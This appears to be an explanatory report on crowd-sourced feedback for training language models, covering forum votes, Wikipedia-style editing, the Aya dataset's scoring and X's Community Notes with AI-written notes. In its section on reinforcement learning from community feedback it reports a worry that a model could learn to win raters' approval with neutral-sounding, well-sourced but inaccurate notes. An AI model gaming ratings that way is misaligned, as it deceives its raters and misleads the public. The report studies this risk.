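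It is less clear how many people the badges affected. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) modelled thousands of users and concluded that a small group produced the overall pattern, while most didn't respond to the badge. Part of the peak could come from aligning users by when they earned the badge. Someone who votes in bursts is likely to reach the 300th vote during a burst, whether or not they care about the badge. But bursts alone wouldn't explain why voting falls so sharply just afterwards, so some people were probably trying to earn the badge.

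Anderson and colleagues mention that votes on questions were significantly more positive before people earned Electorate than afterwards. Many of the earlier votes may have been apathetic, cast to reach the required 600. This probably does little damage to preference pairs, because the pairs compare answers, not questions. Careless votes on answers would matter more if they went to whichever answer was already on top.

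### Correct, early or popular

An answer can score well because it is correct, because its author posted it early, or because it suits the forum's tastes. Timestamps help researchers account for early posting. They can detect local taste by training a reward model on one forum and testing it on another. The Stanford team's model, trained on all 18 subreddits, predicted the preferred comment 72–73% of the time overall and 65% to 80% of the time on individual subreddits. The team warns that a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. Taste is only part of the reason, since such a model also hasn't learned to judge advice on cars.

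Correctness is the hardest quality to establish from votes. The same researchers caution that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one and that most comments cite no source. They make an exception for AskHistorians, where strict moderators expect citations. On Stack Overflow, a reader can run the code before voting, but the vote doesn't record whether they did. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, Western and English-speaking, so data that covers many subjects doesn't necessarily represent a wide range of people.

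Even so, forum data has advantages over feedback that developers commission. There is much more of it. Existing records yielded 5.8 million Stack Exchange pairs, while OpenAssistant's volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks of all kinds. The questions come from people who wanted to know the answer, so nobody had to invent them. Many of the voters had the same problem, so they had reason to care whether the solution worked, and the questioner who accepts an answer may well have tried it. A popular answer's score also combines far more opinions than OpenAssistant's three rankings.

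Forum pairs contain no machine-written text, a weakness they share with OpenAssistant's rankings. Askell and colleagues replaced the losing Reddit comments with machine-written ones. First-round training on these pairs significantly improved results on a test of common sense and somewhat improved results on judging summaries, possibly because both tests contain machine-written text. But the change discards half of what the voters decided, because the human comment always counts as the better one.

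### Fewer questions and paid access

Stack Overflow now receives very few new questions. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports monthly totals of 207,169 in March 2014, the peak; 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared; 4,166 in December 2025; and 969 in September 2026. These totals exclude deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. Nearly half the drop came before ChatGPT, and many people blame the site's habit of closing questions quickly and treating beginners harshly. Chatbots are still the most likely cause of the decline since then. *A look back before we look forward* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

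The company disputes that the site is dying. Its head of community says, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that 64% of developers visit less often for simple questions, but that they also report asking harder ones and using the site to check AI answers. Harder questions could produce more valuable data. But with so few of them, new programming tools will get little coverage, and old answers can keep high scores after the software has changed.

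Access to the data has changed too. Askell and colleagues used free public copies of both sites, and the Stanford team collected Reddit comments without an agreement with the company. Stack Overflow now advertises a data-licensing product, and Reddit has a deal with Google. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* reports that the deal is worth roughly $60 million a year, but that Reddit may give it up because Google's AI answers keep readers from visiting Reddit. That is about 2% of Reddit's sales, which reached $805 million in the second quarter of 2026. Investors clearly hope for more licensing revenue, as The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that the shares fell 21% when the company announced no new agreements.

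Stack Overflow's reputation rules give contributors no share of licensing income, and many of the most valuable contributors are leaving. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were leaving at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Some may resent the sale of their unpaid work, but there are simpler explanations. Experts can ask a chatbot too, and with hardly any new questions, they have little to answer and few readers to award them points.

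## Correction by editing, and how it differs from points

Reputation points affect what people earn for an answer but leave the answer unchanged. If a Stack Overflow answer contains a command that deletes the wrong files, down-votes lower its score, but the command stays in the text and in any copy that a developer uses for training. Community correction lets someone who spots the bad command replace it in the text, and someone else can check the replacement.

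### Edit, revert, discuss

Wikipedia is the best-known example of correction by editing. A reader who finds a mistake in an article can usually fix it immediately. Another editor who disagrees can revert to the earlier text, and the two can argue about the change on the article's talk page. The site keeps the full history of edits, with the time and account for each, so a bad change is easy to undo.

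This checking usually happens after an edit appears. On the German-language Wikipedia, established editors also have to confirm newcomers' edits before the public can see them, according to *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017). Automated tools also remove some contributions that break the site's rules, which have multiplied over the years.

A paragraph that nobody has changed for a year may be correct, or perhaps nobody who knew better has read it. A revert is easier to interpret because an editor preferred the earlier text. But pairs made from reverted vandalism, like those Askell and colleagues used, mostly teach a model to recognise vandalism, which is much easier than choosing between two honest attempts at a paragraph.

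### Find, fix, verify

Wikipedia's editors choose what to work on. The find-fix-verify method instead divides the work into stages and gives each stage to different people. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2015) built it into *Soylent*, a word processor that sent paragraphs to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

They had found that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended editing tasks were poor, and that workers could do too much as well as too little. One worker, given a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected a single misspelt word, probably the only one the browser had underlined. Another, asked to reword a phrase, wrote ten adjectives in a row where one was needed.

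In the first stage, about ten workers mark passages that need attention, and the software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked. Three to five workers then rewrite each passage. Finally, three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, and nobody can vote on a paragraph they helped rewrite. Separating finding from fixing stops workers from picking the easiest error and ignoring the rest. The vote is meant to catch mistakes introduced by the rewriting.

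If 30% of rewrites are poor and workers err independently, all three rewrites of a passage will be poor only 2.7% of the time. The voters then have to recognise a good one. In a test on five texts with 49 errors, the workers found 33 and the winning rewrites fixed 29. The workers suggested 62 different corrections, 28 of which were ungrammatical. The voters did much better than random choice, which would have picked an ungrammatical correction nearly half the time.

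This was a small test, and most people can recognise bad grammar, but factual errors are harder to spot. The workers missed one mistake because they didn't know what a GUI (a graphical user interface) was, and more voters of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Splitting up the task also makes it hard for a skilled worker to make large changes. In a commentary published with the paper, Kittur (2015) points out that quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several related passages. Fixing a faulty argument in an answer may require that kind of change.

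### What a developer can learn from an edit

Suppose a model writes that water boils at 90°C at sea level, and a user changes this to 100°C. The corrected sentence is a better example for the model to imitate, and the two versions form a preference pair in which the edited one is preferred. The size of the change roughly measures how much work the user had to do. It is usually calculated as edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

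In this example the edit distance is two characters, even though the original was wrong. A user who dislikes the model's tone might rewrite a whole paragraph that contained no errors. Edit distance is therefore a better measure of effort than of accuracy.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study all three uses. They assume that people are more likely to change a worse response into a better one than to do the reverse, by a ratio that depends on how much better it is. Under this assumption, edits follow the Bradley-Terry model:

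$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the original response to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the edited one. The function $c$ is how much users would edit a response on average, and $\tau$ is the weight on drift from the starting model. Responses that need less editing score higher, so developers can train on edits with the same methods they use for votes.

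The same assumption implies that repeated editing improves the text. If every edit has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of producing the best response, each round shrinks the gap between the current responses and the ideal ones to at most $1-\gamma$ of its previous size. With $\gamma = 0.2$, at most 33% of the gap remains after five rounds. This is roughly the hope behind Wikipedia, but the improvement requires editors to agree on what the best text is, because two editors who each prefer their own version can revert each other indefinitely.

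Real users may also stop editing once a response is good enough. To see how this affects training, Misra and colleagues had a language model play users with hidden preferences, such as a taste for brief bullet points. Thorough users edited a response to satisfy all their preferences, while partial editors dealt with only some of them. The researchers then tested the trained models on thorough users and measured how much editing their summaries still needed, relative to the length of the summary:

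| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Learning from preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Training the model to imitate partial edits barely improved it, because it learned to stop where the user had stopped. Training on preference pairs worked somewhat better with partial edits, but made the model worse when the edits were thorough. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, while for emails, preference pairs alone did as well or better. When a different model simulated the test users, imitation and preference pairs performed equally well on summaries after training on partial edits. These results don't show how often real people leave edits unfinished.

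Imitation has another weakness. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a model that was trained to imitate human editors and often returned the original text unchanged, probably because the editors had kept most of the words and copying was usually right. To counter this, the project also trained the model on pairs of good and bad edits, in which half of the bad edits were unchanged copies.

Edits can still contain information that a model doesn't have. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) treats a human-corrected translation as preferred to the machine's original. Before it was trained on these pairs, the translation model did not strongly favor the corrected versions.

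Meta used edits in a similar way for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose the better of two responses and could then improve it by editing it or telling the model what to change. This produced a ranking of three responses, with the improved one first and the rejected one last, which gives three preference pairs instead of one. But two of those pairs depend on the assumption that the change was an improvement, and ranking the improved response first by default lets annotators judge their own work. Find-fix-verify avoids this by having other people vote on the edits.

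### How contributors corrected one another in Aya

The Aya project shows how correction works when volunteers create training data from scratch. Cohere For AI, a research community run by the AI company Cohere, started the project to collect prompts and answers in languages that most datasets neglect. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered.

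The work had three steps. In original annotation, a contributor wrote a prompt and an answer in a language they knew well, and earned two points. In re-annotation, another contributor gave an existing prompt and answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and could edit both. They earned one point for the rating, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the answer. In the final step, annotation feedback, a reviewer saw the texts before and after the edit and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). If the rating was below 5, the reviewer could edit the text again.

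These points gave contributors a reason to make unnecessary edits. They earned one point for reading a good example and leaving it alone, but three for changing a few words in the prompt and the answer. Singh and colleagues excluded the smallest edits from the published dataset by requiring a combined edit distance of at least five characters across the prompt and answer, but this rule had no effect on the points.

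The rule also excluded small corrections that mattered. Changing "worst" to "best" has an edit distance of three, and changing 1949 to 1945 has a distance of one. The project released every original annotation, so if a contributor corrected only a date, the dataset contained the wrong date and left out the correction.

Even the edits that passed the rule didn't replace the originals. A Wikipedia reader sees the latest version of an article, but anyone who trained a model on the whole Aya dataset would have used the faulty answer as well as the corrected one. The final numbers were as follows:

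| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Original annotations | 138,844 |
| Edits of original annotations | 43,641 |
| Edits of existing datasets rewritten as prompts and answers | 11,013 |
| Edits of machine translations | 7,757 |
| Edits of xP3, an earlier multilingual collection | 2,859 |
| Total | 204,114 |

At most 31% of the original annotations have an edited version in the dataset, and the share is lower if contributors edited some of them more than once. Many of the rest probably needed no changes, since originals received a thumbs-up about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for xP3. But Singh and colleagues don't guarantee that someone checked every entry.

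The project did much better on diversity of language. The dataset covers 65 languages, and only about 2% of it is in English, compared with over 40% of OpenAssistant's messages. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most examples, at 14,597. Singh and colleagues credit community, identity and social justice for people's willingness to contribute. The project also offered other rewards, including certificates and project clothing for people who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions.

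### Quality and length in the Aya Score

Aya's first leaderboard counted points for completed work. Halfway through the project, the team introduced the Aya Score, which also took account of other contributors' ratings:

$$\text{Aya Score} = \max(0,\ \bar{q} - 3)\,E + a\,C$$

$E$ is the number of examples a person edited, and $\bar{q}$ is the average rating reviewers gave those edits. $C$ is the number of original annotations the person wrote, and $a$ is the share of reviewed annotations that got a thumbs-up. A rating of 3 means no noticeable difference, so 100 edits are worth nothing if their average rating is 3 and 100 if it is 4.

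This improves on rewarding every edit, but the score still depends heavily on volume. A contributor who writes 100 originals with 90% approval scores 90, while one who writes 300 with 50% approval scores 150. If reviewers judge every original, $aC$ is the number they approved, so a rejected one doesn't lower its author's score. OpenAssistant, in contrast, could deduct points from a writer whose reply reviewers marked as spam.

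Contributors submitted more work and wrote noticeably longer answers after the score appeared. Singh and colleagues credit the score with encouraging more edits, but they had no control group. The project also ran short contests and at some point added Google sign-in, which brought in people from new countries. Its guidelines told contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, so answers might have grown longer without any score.

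It is also unclear whether the longer answers were better. Editing lengthened answers by 25% on average, and by 40% when contributors edited Aya's own originals. Across the examples, the combined length of prompt and answer correlated weakly with approval, with a coefficient of 0.27, and accounted for about 7% of the variation. Longer answers may have contained more useful information, or reviewers may have approved them because the guidelines favoured fuller answers.

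One question in the dataset asks for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The answer names Salvador, then adds when it was founded, that it was once Brazil's capital, and what its architecture is known for. Some readers would like the extra detail, but each new fact is another chance to make a mistake, and a reviewer has to check them all. If a developer used such edits as preference pairs, the preferred text would usually be the longer one, which would add to the common bias towards length.

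The Aya Score therefore probably rewarded a mix of effort, quality and length. Fact-checking a sample of answers from before and after its introduction would have shown whether accuracy also improved.

### When nobody else can correct the work

One Aya contributor made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that lacked a proper question. They had used part of a text as the prompt and the next part as the answer. An instruction such as "complete this extract" would have made these examples usable. Reviewers could add it to each one by hand, but that doesn't help the contributor unless they hear about the correction. Explaining the format to them after the first few submissions would have been far easier.

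Other languages had too few people for much correction of any kind. In 12 of the 65 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the examples. Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each, so nobody else could correct that person's work. Reviewers could see who had made an edit, so in a group of three or four they might have hesitated to give a low rating to someone who would soon be rating them.

OpenAssistant had the same shortage of people and left conversations unfinished until enough volunteers had checked them. Aya published any language with at least 50 contributions, whether or not a second person had checked them. Aya's rule is better for diversity, but users of the dataset have to find out for themselves how accurate the Zulu examples are.

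More publicity or better rewards might have attracted more reviewers in some languages but would have made little difference in others. Aya's Burmese group, for example, began with 35 enthusiastic volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

### How awards and reverts affect contributors

Correction depends on people continuing to contribute, and two randomised experiments on Wikipedia suggest that recognition helps keep them contributing. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, studied the barnstar, an award that one editor posts on another's page. They selected 200 editors from the most active 1%, none of whom had received a barnstar before, and gave one to each editor in a randomly chosen half.

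Over the next 90 days, the median editor with a barnstar was 60% more productive than the median editor without one. Output fell in both groups, so the award slowed a decline. The published totals are 2.94 and 2.21 times each group's output in the 30 days before the award. These totals match the 60% difference only if they include those 30 days, in which case the award group kept up about 65% of its earlier pace and the control group about 40%.

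Twelve of the editors with a barnstar later received another from someone else, compared with two in the control group. These twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients. Having one award seems to have made another more likely, much as early up-votes attract later ones, so a collection of awards is a doubtful measure of merit.

Gallus tested awards on 4,007 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia between September 2012 and July 2013. After screening out vandals and advertisers, she gave a randomly chosen group a digital award called "Edelweiss with Star". In the following month, 42% of the recipients were active, compared with 35% of the others. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. Recipients remained more likely to be active throughout the following year.

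Neither experiment measured the quality of the edits. Gallus also avoided using the number of edits as a measure, because one person may save a whole article at once while another saves every small change. In both experiments the award came as a surprise, so nobody could take shortcuts to earn it. The results are good evidence that thanking volunteers keeps more of them active, but weaker evidence about leaderboards, where people know in advance what earns points.

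Reverts appear to discourage contributors. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl examined 400,000 revisions and found that people contributed less after someone reverted their work, especially if they were new. Those who continued did better work afterwards, so reverts may also teach people what the community expects. The study was observational, so some of the newcomers who wrote poor edits might have left anyway.

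*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) also attributes a fall in the share of newcomers who stayed on Wikipedia to the site's quality controls, including its automated tools for rejecting edits. One possible remedy is to make reverts less abrupt. *NICE* (Halfaker, Song and colleagues, 2011) presents an interface designed to improve communication between the editor who reverts and the editor whose work is reverted, and tests it in a controlled experiment on the live site.

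Reverting a poor contribution improves a training dataset immediately, but it may later lead the contributor to leave. Wikipedia has plenty of other editors when a newcomer leaves. If a language in the dataset has only five contributors, losing one removes a fifth of the people who can write or check its examples.

### Correction and points compared

The main differences are as follows:

| | Reputation points | Community correction |
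|---|---|---|
| What the system records | Completed tasks, votes and ratings, added up for each account | The text before and after a change, usually with the editor's name |
| Who gets credit | The person who did the task or wrote the popular answer | Often unclear, because several people may have shaped the final text |
| When errors are fixed | Only if someone separately edits or removes the answer | When someone who recognises the error reads the text and changes it |
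| Gaming it invites | Fast, passable work, pleasing the raters, trading votes | Needless edits, padding, reverting opponents until they give up |
| Training data that results | Ratings, rankings and pairs of separate answers | Better examples, and pairs that differ only where someone made a change |

Correction has a clear advantage for accuracy when both answers to a question are wrong, because an editor can supply the right one. This depends on finding someone who knows the answer, and a confident editor can just as easily replace a correct statement with a wrong one.

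Votes are usually more reliable than edits because they take seconds, so many people can judge the same pair. Editing takes longer, so a text may have only one editor, and treating that person's version as the winner amounts to trusting a single vote. Having a second person review the edit solves much of this problem. Aya's feedback step could identify edits that had made the text worse, and a developer could then reverse the preference or discard the pair.

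Editing could increase or reduce the diversity of the data. Voting can push minority tastes to the bottom of the page but leaves them in the data, while editing can remove them altogether, for example if a contributor from Lisbon "corrects" the spelling of one from São Paulo. Aya let contributors label their dialect, which helps with this problem, but the platform had no way to correct a wrong language label.

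None of these projects compared the two arrangements directly, and most used both. Aya gave points for corrections, and Wikipedia's editors give one another awards. OpenAssistant awarded deferred points and removed bad messages, and Stack Overflow lets people earn moderation privileges through their reputation. Contributors to Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, write corrections to other people's posts and rate one another's notes.

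The effect of such mixed systems depends largely on which corrections earn credit. Aya's original points rewarded editing itself, which encouraged people to change things. Giving credit only for edits that an independent reviewer considers an improvement would give contributors less reason to make needless changes, but would require more reviewers. Contributors should also get as much credit for correctly leaving a good answer alone as for improving a bad one, or they will keep finding things to change.

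## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

On most voting sites, a large group can push an answer it likes to the top however strongly everyone else objects. On Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, contributors rate one another's notes on misleading posts as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful.

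X, then Twitter, launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. The pilot showed the note that the most contributors had rated helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors tended to approve notes by their political allies. The company then switched to the present method. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. X publishes the code and the ratings, and its help page states that staff can't edit notes.

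### How the scoring works

The software predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ as follows:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u\, g_n$$

Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The overall mean, $\mu$, is a baseline for all ratings, $h_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's viewpoint, $g_n$. It raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

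The software estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best predict the actual ratings, without being told any rater's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out that the resulting viewpoints line up closely with left and right in politics. In the version described in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.4 and labels it Not Helpful if $i_n$ is below −0.05. Notes in between need more ratings.

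Suppose the same 20 people rate two notes. Fifteen lean left, with a viewpoint of −1, and five lean right, with a viewpoint of +1. They are equally lenient, so $h_u$ is zero, and $\mu$ is 0.2. One note disputes a politician's budget figures. All the left-leaning raters find it helpful and all the right-leaning raters find it unhelpful. The other note points out that a photo of a flood is ten years old. Twelve left-leaning and three right-leaning raters find it helpful, and the rest find it unhelpful.

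| | Budget note | Flood note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average of all 20 ratings | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint, $g_n$ | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Note's helpfulness, $i_n$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For the budget note, the formula requires $0.2 + i_n - g_n = 1$ for the left and $0.2 + i_n + g_n = 0$ for the right, which gives a helpfulness $i_n$ of 0.3. Although the two notes have the same average rating, X would show only the flood note.

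This simplified version gives each camp equal weight regardless of size, so a right-leaning rater has three times as much influence as a left-leaning one. The budget note would reach 0.4 if just one of the five right-leaning raters changed their mind. Agreement is also a matter of degree. If all 20 people had rated the budget note Somewhat Helpful, it would still have scored 0.3.

The real system also penalises large values, which pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero until the note has enough ratings to outweigh the penalty. If the penalty weighed as much as two ratings, a note that would score 0.5 without it would score 0.36 after five ratings and 0.42 after ten. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

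### How contributors gain and lose influence

New contributors can rate notes but not write them. Twitter announced in 2022 that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact of zero and could write once it reached five, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe the same threshold. Rating Impact rises when a contributor's rating matches the status the note later receives, and falls when the rating is the opposite of that status. Writers also have a Writing Impact score, and they lose the ability to write if at least three of their last five notes end up Not Helpful.

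A separate set of scores determines whose ratings count. An older copy of the system's documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives this formula for raters:

$$\text{rater helpfulness} = \frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of eligible ratings a person has made and $s$ is the number that matched the note's final status. The penalty $h$ counts notes the person called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. If the result is below 0.66, the software drops that person's ratings from its second round of scoring. Someone with 30 eligible ratings and no penalties needs at least 20 matches to avoid this. A rating is eligible only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, so nobody can raise their score by copying known results.

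For a writer's ratings to count, the share of their notes that became Helpful must also be at least five times the share that became Not Helpful. If X still applies this rule, a writer with an average record would fail it. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026 about 10.4% of human-written notes became Helpful and 9.0% became Not Helpful, excluding notes with too few ratings to judge.

These rules reward people for predicting what a mixed group will decide. Guessing from a note's topic and tone may work nearly as well as reading it carefully. A contributor who thinks a note is correct but expects others to reject it loses points by rating it honestly. They can avoid losing points this way by rating only uncontroversial notes.

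Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs of both kinds of behaviour after Twitter introduced the Impact scores in September 2022. The share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, ratings became less correlated with how well the rater's viewpoint matched the note's, with the correlation falling from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also devoted a smaller share of their activity to controversial notes, a fall of 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

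This is reasonable evidence of conformity, but other explanations are possible. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and the company changed owners that October. One would also expect a weaker link between viewpoints and ratings if contributors had become fairer.

The researchers suggest weighting raters by how predictable they are, given their viewpoint and leniency, instead of by how often they match the outcome. A person who consistently disagreed with the majority would then keep their influence. On past data, this weighting cut the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, and the mean error by 6%. But someone who always votes for their own side is also very easy to predict, even if they rate carelessly.

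### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

The ratings could also train language models to write notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of them work on Community Notes at X.

In the proposed system, people and language models both write notes, but only people rate them. A model selects a post that is likely to spread or that users have flagged, searches for evidence, compares conflicting sources and drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft along with any human-written notes, and the scoring formula determines whether the draft appears.

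A reward model then learns from the ratings to predict how different types of rater would judge a note. Software combines these predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness score $i_n$, and the language model learns to write notes that score higher.

Suppose a model writes a sharply worded draft with predicted ratings of 0.9 from the left and 0.3 from the right, and a neutral draft with 0.8 and 0.7. If four-fifths of raters lean left, both drafts have a predicted average of 0.78, so an ordinary reward model that predicted this average would score them equally. With a baseline of 0.2, the predicted helpfulness is 0.40 for the sharp draft and 0.55 for the neutral one, so RLCF would train the model towards the neutral draft.

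Li and colleagues' most serious concern is that a model trained this way could learn to persuade raters without being accurate. It could write notes that sound neutral and cite plenty of sources but contain errors that raters might miss. Li and colleagues also worry that models will settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest giving some reward for new approaches as well as for high scores.

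People may also stop writing notes if models usually write them first, and raters may face far more notes than they can read. Li and colleagues propose reusing approved notes on similar posts, and showing raters a few distinct notes instead of many near-copies. To help raters find errors, two AI systems could argue for and against a note while a person judges the dispute.

### Results from AI-written notes

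X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Outside developers can run their own, but they have to earn the right to publish, and their daily limit depends on how raters judge their notes. An AI writer's hit rate is the share of its notes that become Helpful minus the share that become Not Helpful. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

The dominant AI writers are X's own, as DiResta (2026) also reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. X's main system, the Community Writer, uses a version of the company's Grok model with extra training on what contributors previously found helpful. This is close to the RLCF proposal, although Miller and colleagues describe the training only in outline.

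In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for the best human writers. When it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

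These results are impressive, but they come from X's own team, and "Helpful" means that raters approved a note, not that anyone checked its facts. The training may also explain only part of the results. Other software selects posts that are likely to get a Helpful note, rejects weak drafts and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. This saves raters' time, but it also reduces how many ratings failed notes receive.

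Li and Bakker offer more independent evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13% became Helpful, versus 18% of the human notes. But X's rules made the AI writer wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, versus 51 for the human notes).

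Individual ratings are a fairer comparison, and the AI notes did better on them. Raters near the political centre scored AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes. The advantage was smaller among people with stronger views, and the fitted equation implies that it disappears at a viewpoint score of about 0.55 on the right and −1 on the left. When the same person rated both an AI and a human note on a post, 71% of comparisons were ties, and the AI note won only 54% of the rest.

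Raters' reasons are relevant to the worry about persuasion. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human-written ones with good sources, and less likely to call them biased. But among raters who criticised a note, about the same share called it incorrect whether a person or the AI had written it. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come from sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters found them more accurate. Critics were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the model had corrected a joke.

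It's harder to tell whether AI is driving human writers away. X published 86% more Helpful notes a day in September 2026 than it did just before the first AI writer arrived. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, everyone else produced about 89 Helpful notes for every 100 published daily before. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so human output has probably fallen. But Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in October 2025 that the number of active authors had mostly declined that year, so the decline probably began before AI writers could have caused much of it.

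People can also improve AI-written notes without writing their own. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and the notes generally became more helpful. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim helped most.

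Even so, fewer Collaborative Notes became Helpful than notes by people or AI alone, largely because they received too few ratings. The system treats each accepted suggestion as a new note, which may contribute to the shortage.

### Missing notes, delays and organised voting

Most proposed notes never appear. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note had none that reached Helpful status. X's defenders can argue that showing no note is better than showing one that half the audience distrusts, but many of these notes haven't failed any test of agreement. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of appearing whatever the raters thought.

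Delay is a serious problem. A note takes 15 hours on average to appear, and by then the post has typically reached 80% of its audience, according to another study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite. Writing notes with AI should shorten the delay, but the notes still have to wait for human raters. X also began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes were slow to appear, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

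Neither problem matters as much for training a language model, because a rating that arrives a week late is still useful and a note that X never shows still has ratings. The shortage of ratings does matter, because notes with only a few ratings have unreliable scores.

Organised voting is a problem for both uses. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had been showing as Helpful but lost that status after about a day. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found at least twenty other similar requests from this channel or another.

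Requiring agreement makes it harder for one camp to promote a misleading note, since the note also needs approval from accounts that the software places in the other camp. But a camp can block a note on its own. In the worked example, the flood note's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 if the three right-leaning people who liked it changed their ratings, even though 60% of all raters would still find it helpful.

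Ordinary enthusiasm can have a similar effect. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports simulations that removed some raters and recalculated which notes would appear. The result often depended on a few dozen very active people. The filters on raters give some protection against careless or hostile voting, but they don't limit the influence of a small group whose ratings usually match the outcome.

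### Agreement and truth

Two camps can agree on something false, especially if neither knows much about the subject, or disagree about something true. One report that Mohammadi and colleagues cite found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election were never displayed on X.

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some topics. A study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% were entirely accurate. Authoritative sources on vaccines are easy to find, so the figure may not hold for breaking news or obscure technical claims. Requiring agreement probably lets few inaccurate notes through but also leaves many accurate ones unpublished.

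Training a reward model requires examples of both good and bad text, so this imbalance could cause trouble. If a developer treated every note that X didn't show as a bad example, the model would learn to avoid true statements that one side dislikes. Leaving undecided notes out, or treating them as uncertain, would be much safer.

### Feedback that suits this method

The method would work best for language model answers on subjects where people divide into fairly stable camps but can still recognise a fair answer. Examples include summaries of political disputes, descriptions of controversial people and corrections of popular rumours. An ordinary vote on these answers would mostly measure which camp had more raters. A score based on agreement would favour wording and evidence that both sides accept.

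Requiring agreement between opposing camps helps less when what divides them is unrelated to the question. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters may both miss the same bug in a program, and running the code is a better test. The requirement also suits matters of taste poorly. If half of users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, the score would favour a compromise, when the model could adapt to each person.

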